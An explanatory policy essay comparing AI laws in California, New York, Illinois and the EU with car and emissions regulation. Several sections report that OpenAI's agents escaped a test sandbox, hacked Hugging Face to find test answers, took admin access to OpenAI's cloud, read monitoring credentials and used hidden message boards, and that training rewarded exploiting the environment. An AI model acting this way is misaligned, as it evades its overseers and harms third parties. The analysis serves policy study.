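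A good average safety record can hide a specific fault. On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a closed construction area on Route 101, and that another had apparently tried to get round a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, but these evidently hadn't solved the problem. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that the problem is fixed.

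*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the construction incident caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV could act without waiting for either. It could also ban only freeway driving, so the cars kept running on city streets. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reports that the order covers driverless testing as well as commercial rides, so Waymo can't reclassify its freeway trips as tests. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company went further than the order required and paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

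Restricting a company's permit, unlike fining it, doesn't require the regulator to estimate what the company gained by being careless. The company loses the revenue from the restricted service until it fixes the fault, so it has a reason to fix it quickly. It is too early to know whether this ban will work better than the measures taken in May.

### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI has some of the features that made the car standards work. A few large companies make the products, much of the harm falls on outsiders, and California is a big enough market to influence what companies sell elsewhere. AI companies also know far more than regulators about what is feasible, as carmakers did.

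The EPA knew too little about emissions control, so it demanded evidence and built its own expertise. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, explains that reliable information was scarce because a legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing research on emissions. The EPA therefore required test results from catalyst makers too, who had a commercial interest in showing that the limits could be met. An AI regulator could similarly seek evidence from companies that sell safeguards, or from rivals that have already adopted one, before accepting a developer's claim that a safeguard is infeasible.

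A regulator can measure exhaust and count frequent accidents such as car crashes, but the figures are much less useful for rare events, even with driverless cars. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about three deaths over the 270 million miles Waymo's cars have driven. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 1 in 20 chance of covering that distance without a death.

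The absence of catastrophes is almost no evidence that a law has worked, because catastrophes are rare anyway. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 in 100 each year, ten years without one would be about 90% likely. If a new law cut the annual chance to 1 in 1,000, that likelihood would rise only to 99%. Regulators would have to count smaller warning signs, such as AI systems escaping from test environments, and BP's experience shows how easily a company can count the wrong ones.

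The risk that a model escapes control has no agreed measure like the grams per mile used for car emissions. Some narrower dangers are easier to measure. A regulator could hire experts to try to get a model's help with a biological weapon and set a maximum rate at which they succeed, leaving developers to choose their own safeguards. Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. AI models can sometimes recognise tests too, perhaps without anybody having programmed them to. The best remedy from the car industry is to keep checking products in ordinary use and make companies fix the ones that fail.

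Carmakers had slow product cycles. They needed about two years to prepare a factory for a new model, and Congress gave them almost four years' notice. With the same notice, an AI rule that took effect today would date from early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. A regulator therefore needs the power to update its tests without waiting for a new law, though this could make it easier for companies to lobby for delays.

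A large benefit of AI's fast product cycles is that safer models can quickly replace older ones. Decades after the Clean Air Act, old cars still produced most car pollution, because the government couldn't replace everyone's car. A provider that hasn't published its model's weights can replace the model for every customer in a day.

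## What have the state laws changed at AI companies?

So far, state laws have changed what AI companies publish, and what states can enforce against them, more than what the companies build. The American states that regulate frontier AI require the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. They have set no limit comparable to the grams-per-mile limit that the Clean Air Act gave carmakers.

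California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similarly severe harm. Before training a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down, and later they would have needed an outside audit every year. The fine for a first serious violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing power.

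Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A year later he signed SB 53, another bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It also covers only very large models, but it dropped the earlier bill's duty of care, shutdown requirement and audits, and kept mainly disclosure duties.

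### What SB 53 requires

The law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces in full, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties fall only on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The clause on fines also names only large developers, so a startup with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must still report serious incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

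A large developer has to publish a safety framework covering ten topics. They include:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does when a model crosses one;
- its use of outside assessors;
- its protection of unreleased model weights;
- the risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

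The developer must then comply with the framework. It may change the framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk or specify which tests a developer must run.

When it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The word "any" matters, because a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. (It might still be breaking its own framework.)

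Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public records requests. The office will publish anonymised annual totals from January 2027, so nobody outside the government yet knows how many incidents companies reported in 2026.

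Employees can see what happens inside an AI company long before regulators can, and SB 53 protects some of them if they speak up. A developer may not punish a protected employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. But SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

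Only the Attorney General can enforce the publishing and reporting duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. The earlier reasoning about expected penalties implies that this is far too little to deter a company that would gain tens of millions by skipping a precaution.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) repeat most of SB 53. All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same definition of a critical safety incident.

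| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
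| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common regulatory model for frontier developers. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer is unlikely to give up that much business to avoid publishing a framework, and it can use nearly the same documents in all three states.

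Earlier versions of New York's law were much tougher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that amendments cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to their present levels. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final text omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

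New York kept a power that California's law lacks: its new office can write regulations. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), these may require further information after a critical safety incident. Large developers will share the cost of the office, and none may operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is closer to registration than licensing, because the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts.

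### Why a vague promise is safer than a strict one

Under all three laws, a company decides what to promise and can be fined for breaking its promises. Suppose a careful developer makes ten specific promises, such as having two outside teams test every model for help with biological weapons. If it has an independent 95% chance of keeping each promise in a given year, it has about a 40% chance of breaking at least one. A rival that promises only to "consider outside testing where appropriate" has almost no chance of breaking its promise. The laws therefore expose the careful developer to more legal risk, even if it does far more testing.

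The fines are too small to make this a strong incentive on their own. In the example, the careful company would expect an average of half a violation a year, or at most $500,000 in annual fines. It would probably worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit that used its own framework as evidence. Higher fines would give companies more reason to keep their promises, but would also discourage them from making any they might break.

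Vagueness has some drawbacks for a company too. Business customers read these frameworks, and an empty one may put them off. New York's law requires each developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten topics, while California's requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's wording gives its Attorney General a better argument against an empty framework, though courts have yet to decide how much detail is enough.

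In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) see a good reason to let companies write their own rules at first. AI changes so fast that a detailed law may lock in bad policies, while waiting leaves the public unprotected. Under SB 53, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then check what the companies say. Ziosi and colleagues expect early choices, including how detailed frameworks should be, to shape California's policy for years. Their argument depends heavily on the checks, because without them the state will learn mainly what companies choose to write about themselves.

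### The complaints about OpenAI's releases

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity risk, a rating it had never given before. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold for that rating but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that a promise in OpenAI's framework applied to models with this rating. Fortune (2026) explained that the framework required special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that a high cybersecurity rating alone did not require them. It conceded that its framework was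 "ambiguous" about this, and said that it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

Both features of the dispute fit the worry about incentives. OpenAI's loose wording gave it a defence that it would not have had with a precise promise. Its caution also exposed it to the complaint, because a company that had waited for firm evidence before using the "High" rating would not have faced one.

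In May OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the new legal requirements. In this one, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to give it a risk tier from one to three in each category. An outsider could check whether OpenAI kept this promise.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project checked OpenAI's releases and found no tiers in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini that companies are free to choose their rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it."

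OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. It said the newer document explains how its practices correspond to particular legal requirements.

That reply is fairly convincing for cybersecurity, where OpenAI published a severe rating under another name. It is weak for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess as a category. SB 53 requires a developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework. So OpenAI seems either to have assigned tiers for loss of control and left them out of its published summaries, or to have broken its framework by not assigning any.

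By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53 over either complaint. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Even so, the law improves on the 2023 White House commitments, which nobody could enforce. A small nonprofit can now compare two public documents and give a state prosecutor a specific allegation, though the prosecutor still has to decide that the case is worth bringing.

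### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the law's other main duty, incident reporting. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no connection to the internet.

The sandbox did have one indirect connection, a service that fetched software packages from outside. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to work their way to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox. The main events, largely as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises them from OpenAI's later technical report, were these:

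| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, but the staff on call decide not to stop the test |
| July | Agents run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copy four private code repositories |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
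| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI's accounts of how it found out are hard to reconcile. OpenAI said in its July announcement that its own security team had discovered the activity. But California's Attorney General alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. OpenAI may have noticed odd activity without understanding it.

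OpenAI's technical report also found that training may have encouraged the behaviour. In some training runs, agents whose proper tools were broken learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings instead, and were sometimes rewarded for finishing the task that way.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

After an AI model escaped and attacked another company, California officials concluded that the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting under SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic AI risk, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

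A critical safety incident has to be one of four things:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to bring such behaviour out.

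Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so deception was the only remaining ground for mandatory reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents may have deceived OpenAI by cheating on its test, or may simply have used every available means to solve the task. It was also unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED reported that it did. The deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought would be the hardest element to prove because the damage was limited.

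One could argue the last point the other way, since the attack involved two of the three kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But a duty to report within 15 days does little good if lawyers can argue for months about whether it applies. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials need a report to find out how dangerous an event was, so the law shouldn't require proof of danger before anyone has to report.

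The threshold also means that if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would probably not have to report the theft unless somebody was injured. The same is true in New York and Illinois, which use the same definition. Their 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies to the same very rare events.

SB 1047 would have made it easier to argue for reporting. Under its definition, a model acting autonomously in ways its user had not requested counted as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm, even without deception or an injury. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. By September, Pho reports, he thought Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

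Even if a report had been compulsory, the state would have learned little from it. Under SB 53, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. Officials would also have wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the models had received and whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving agencies the power to demand such details and to narrow or broaden the reporting rules as they learn which events matter. They would let companies file many reports at regular intervals, so that engineers can deal with an emergency before writing about it.

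### What OpenAI asked for, and what the states did

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August, a month after admitting its role in the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation and, at every stage of development, to protect against models that get round internal security.

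The proposal would fill a gap, but OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This describes the attack on Hugging Face almost exactly. It seems to leave out the 19 July incident, in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own cloud. That incident was arguably more worrying for catastrophic risk, because a model that controls its developer's systems may be able to interfere with the tools meant to contain it. The agents had read login details for one of OpenAI's security monitoring tools.

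State prosecutors acted without waiting for an amendment. On 4 August several attorneys general criticised OpenAI, in a letter sent by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), for failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was really isolated. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. California opened a formal investigation in August and served its own subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November.

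The first page of California's complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The older laws have an advantage for the state because it is asking a court to order OpenAI to change how it works, and SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling investigators. The Attorney General says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

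The investigation still produced a more revealing figure than anything companies have published under SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Fines could reach $80 million if a court counted each loss of control as a separate breach of OpenAI's framework, but it seems much more likely to count one breach or a handful.

OpenAI did take some precautions in 2026 that slowed its work. It shut down the prototype that had led the attack, tightened its infrastructure at what it called "the cost of research velocity", paused some work on models and delayed the release of Astra until early September. But these precautions followed a public embarrassment, and no state AI law required them. The investigations may have added to the pressure, but they relied mostly on general powers that states had before SB 53.

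SB 53 may have affected safety in ways that outsiders can't see. For example, a developer might fix a weakness before describing its security to the state. Most leading developers also had frameworks before 2026, as stated in the law's findings, which left less room for a dramatic change. The law may matter most for a company that would otherwise have published nothing, or for one that wants to drop a promise and now has to explain why.

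### Letting private auditors do the checking

A state emergency office has few people who can judge whether a frontier model is safe, so one option is to have private specialists check. In September 2026 California enacted two bills on independent audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405, as first proposed, would have required AI auditors to enrol in a public register and given people a way to report an auditor's misconduct.

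Other governments are considering similar systems. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which large developers would hire "independent verification organizations" that the federal government licenses and oversees. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

The idea comes largely from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate at which a model gives dangerous help with weapons. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve this outcome, and each AI company must hire one of them and follow its rules. The regulators compete to find cheaper and less burdensome ways to meet the government's target. The government inspects them and withdraws the licence of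 any that fail.

Private regulators are attractive because they could pay enough to hire technical experts, change their methods quickly and profit from inventing better tests. But the companies choose their regulator, and they may prefer the most lenient. The government can prevent this only if it can measure the outcome independently. Until there is an agreed measure of loss of control, the government would struggle to tell an efficient regulator from a lax one in that area.

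Illinois has the first American law that requires independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and forbids the developer to make payment depend on the results. The auditor gets access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Its report must identify material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

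These are sensible protections, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can replace it the next year. Suppose an audit is worth $2 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the client for five more years. Reporting a serious fault would make the client 40 percentage points more likely to leave, an expected loss of $4 million. Keeping quiet would carry a 5% chance that the fault comes out and the auditor loses $40 million in other business, an expected loss of $2 million. An auditor that cares only about money would keep quiet, even though its fee doesn't depend on what it finds.

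If the state assigned auditors for a fixed term, an auditor would no longer lose $4 million by being honest. Alternatively, the state could repeat some of the audits. If this raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 15%, silence would cost the auditor an expected $6 million, more than the $4 million honesty costs.

A field experiment on factories in Gujarat, India, suggests that such changes work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared the usual system, in which each factory hired its own pollution auditor, with one in which the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable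 report. Auditors' findings would be harder to recheck for AI, but auditors of AI companies have the same temptation to please their clients.

A shortage of experts makes independence even harder. *Trust but Verify* reports that, since working on it, one writer has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one adviser to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and people who understand frontier models are bound to be in demand. But an auditor's staff may go easy on a client they hope to work for one day, even if the state pays the fee.

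The weakness of the frameworks also limits the Illinois audit. The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks and disclosure, which mostly requires it to publish certain documents and keep the commitments it makes in them. A developer that commits to little in its framework can pass an honest audit while taking few precautions. To prevent that, a legislature would have to specify what a framework must achieve.

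## What does the EU AI Act demand, and how is it enforced?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks they find, while the American state laws mostly require them to publish their own rules and follow them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's duties on these developers through its AI Office. The Commission can impose far larger fines than California can and take a model off the European market. By early December 2026, it had asked many companies for information but had announced no fine or recall.

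### Which models the strictest duties cover

The Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the definition that accompanies *Article 55*, such a risk must come from a model's most advanced capabilities, be able to spread at scale along the supply chain, and have a significant effect on the EU market. That effect can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum death toll or financial loss, so a million small frauds could count, though they presumably fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk.

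A company can't easily tell from this wording whether the duties apply to its model, so the Act also has a simpler test based on computing power. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* says that the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model has systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission but may argue that its model is an exception, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes.

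The Commission can also designate a smaller model, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The Commission's criteria include test results, the number of users and access to tools. This power could cover a dangerous model that was trained with fairly little compute. A company that offers its model in the EU has the same duties whether it is based in California, China or France.

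### How the Code of Practice turns the duties into steps

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four further duties for models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm;
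- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- monitor, report and address serious incidents;
- maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to mitigate is the main advance on the state laws, but the Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter asks a provider to do the following:

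1. Write a framework for managing systemic risk, and run lighter tests at set points while developing a model.
2. Identify the model's risks, always including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.
3. Analyse each risk, normally with help from independent outside evaluators.
4. Compare the results with risk tiers that it has defined in advance, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.
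5. If the risk is not acceptable, add safeguards or hold the model back.
6. Protect the model's weights from thieves, including insiders.
7. Give the AI Office a report justifying these decisions, normally by the time it releases the model.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of a model's weights counts as a breach even if nobody is hurt, unlike in California.

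A provider still chooses its own tiers, so it has some of the same incentive to be vague as a developer in California. But in the EU, the AI Office receives the reasoning behind the choice, including parts the public never sees, and can challenge it.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

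The Act still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the Code. *Article 55* requires a provider that doesn't follow the Code or a European standard to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. A signatory doesn't have to devise and defend its own method, and the Commission must take the signatory's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

### The Commission's powers

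The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out what it can do now:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Test a model, or have others test it, and demand the access needed to do so |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply or add safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
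| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can require safeguards only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It therefore needs people who can test frontier models well enough to defend their findings against the developer's experts.

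Before requiring anything, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. This could be useful because AI companies have often rewritten their voluntary promises.

For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the fixed sum of €15 million is the higher limit, so a young developer can't count on a trivial fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* also allows fines for failing to provide requested information properly. Without that rule, a company with something to hide might find it cheaper not to answer.

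The AI Office has also tried to make violations easier to report. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. These firms may notice errors in a provider's documentation long before an official does.

### Why losing the market can cost more than the fine

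If a provider earns a share *s* of its turnover in the EU, a complete ban there costs it as much in lost sales as the maximum fine after

0.03 / *s* years.

With *s* at 20%, that is 0.15 years, or about eight weeks. The developer with a turnover of $10 billion would lose $2 billion in sales over a full year, nearly seven times the maximum fine. (Its lost profit would be smaller, because it would save the cost of serving those customers, but some of them might never come back.)

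A ban also puts pressure on a company sooner than a fine does, as with California's freeway ban and Waymo. A company pays a fine only at the end of a long proceeding, and it can set money aside in the meantime.

The threat is weaker than this arithmetic suggests, because European businesses would lose the model too. A travel agency in Lisbon whose chatbot ran on the model would have to find another provider at short notice. The Commission would be reluctant to cause that much disruption, and developers know it. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely, but advises firms to prepare for losing a model and to make switching easy. If many firms did so, the Commission could threaten a restriction more credibly. Limiting one version or feature would also do less damage than a full recall.

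Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools but points out another way around it. A provider can say that it has fixed the fault, or that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Pandit would like regulators to specify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its provider has dealt with the safety problems. Such a requirement could also apply to the developer's later models.

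### Can the Act reach a model in the laboratory?

A market ban does not directly affect a prototype that was never on the market. It is also unclear how far the Act's other powers cover the kind of testing that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The case against coverage rests on the Act's definitions. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the privacy association IAPP, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company offers something for sale. On this view, laboratory accidents fall under other laws.

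The text in RGPD's *Article 55* requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. The Commission told Soares that these duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

The Commission's reading is easier to defend for a model that the developer later sells, because the duty to assess risks from development would mean very little if it began only after development had ended. It is harder to defend for a prototype that never leaves the company, even though such a prototype may be more capable and have fewer safeguards than anything on sale.

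OpenAI could also point out that the attack happened in July 2026, when the duties already applied but the Commission did not yet have the power to enforce them. The Commission could partly avoid this problem by focusing on what OpenAI did after 2 August, such as how it reassessed the risk and what it reported.

### Enforcement since August

Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed them publicly on 1 September, which is probably why some outlets give a later date.

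Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with copyright rules. It also sent some developers of the most advanced models questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission wanted to know how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety advice and how they monitored models after release. The Commission didn't write to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some.

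It had also begun to receive incident reports. According to Euractiv, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU under the AI Act. California's law hadn't required a report of the attack, so the European rules appear to have given officials information that California's did not. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

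OpenAI's reporting of other incidents was worse. In May its models escaped from testing and attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required. OpenAI did file a report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission wouldn't say when it received that report, and Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the company publicly confirmed it.

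The Commission took a harder line in September, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, the AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

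According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission more recently asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question is sensible because a developer that can't monitor its model may not know how many incidents it has had.

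Both companies have replied. The Commission has not published their answers and says publicly only that it is assessing them. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A formal case would therefore probably test whether the Act applies to such research.

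The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has barely one person for each company that received a request in August, based on the staff count in Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The unit may get outside help. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules for choosing independent experts to take part in evaluations. Benifei thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them quickly.

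### What the omnibus law postponed

The AI Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit and assisting in surgery. These rules apply mainly to the companies that build and use such systems, rather than to the provider of the underlying model. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

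| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models: duties | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models: enforcement | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in stand-alone systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

When the European Commission proposed the delay, it blamed missing technical standards and slow national governments. The governments were certainly slow. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025. Waiting for the standards may also save companies money.

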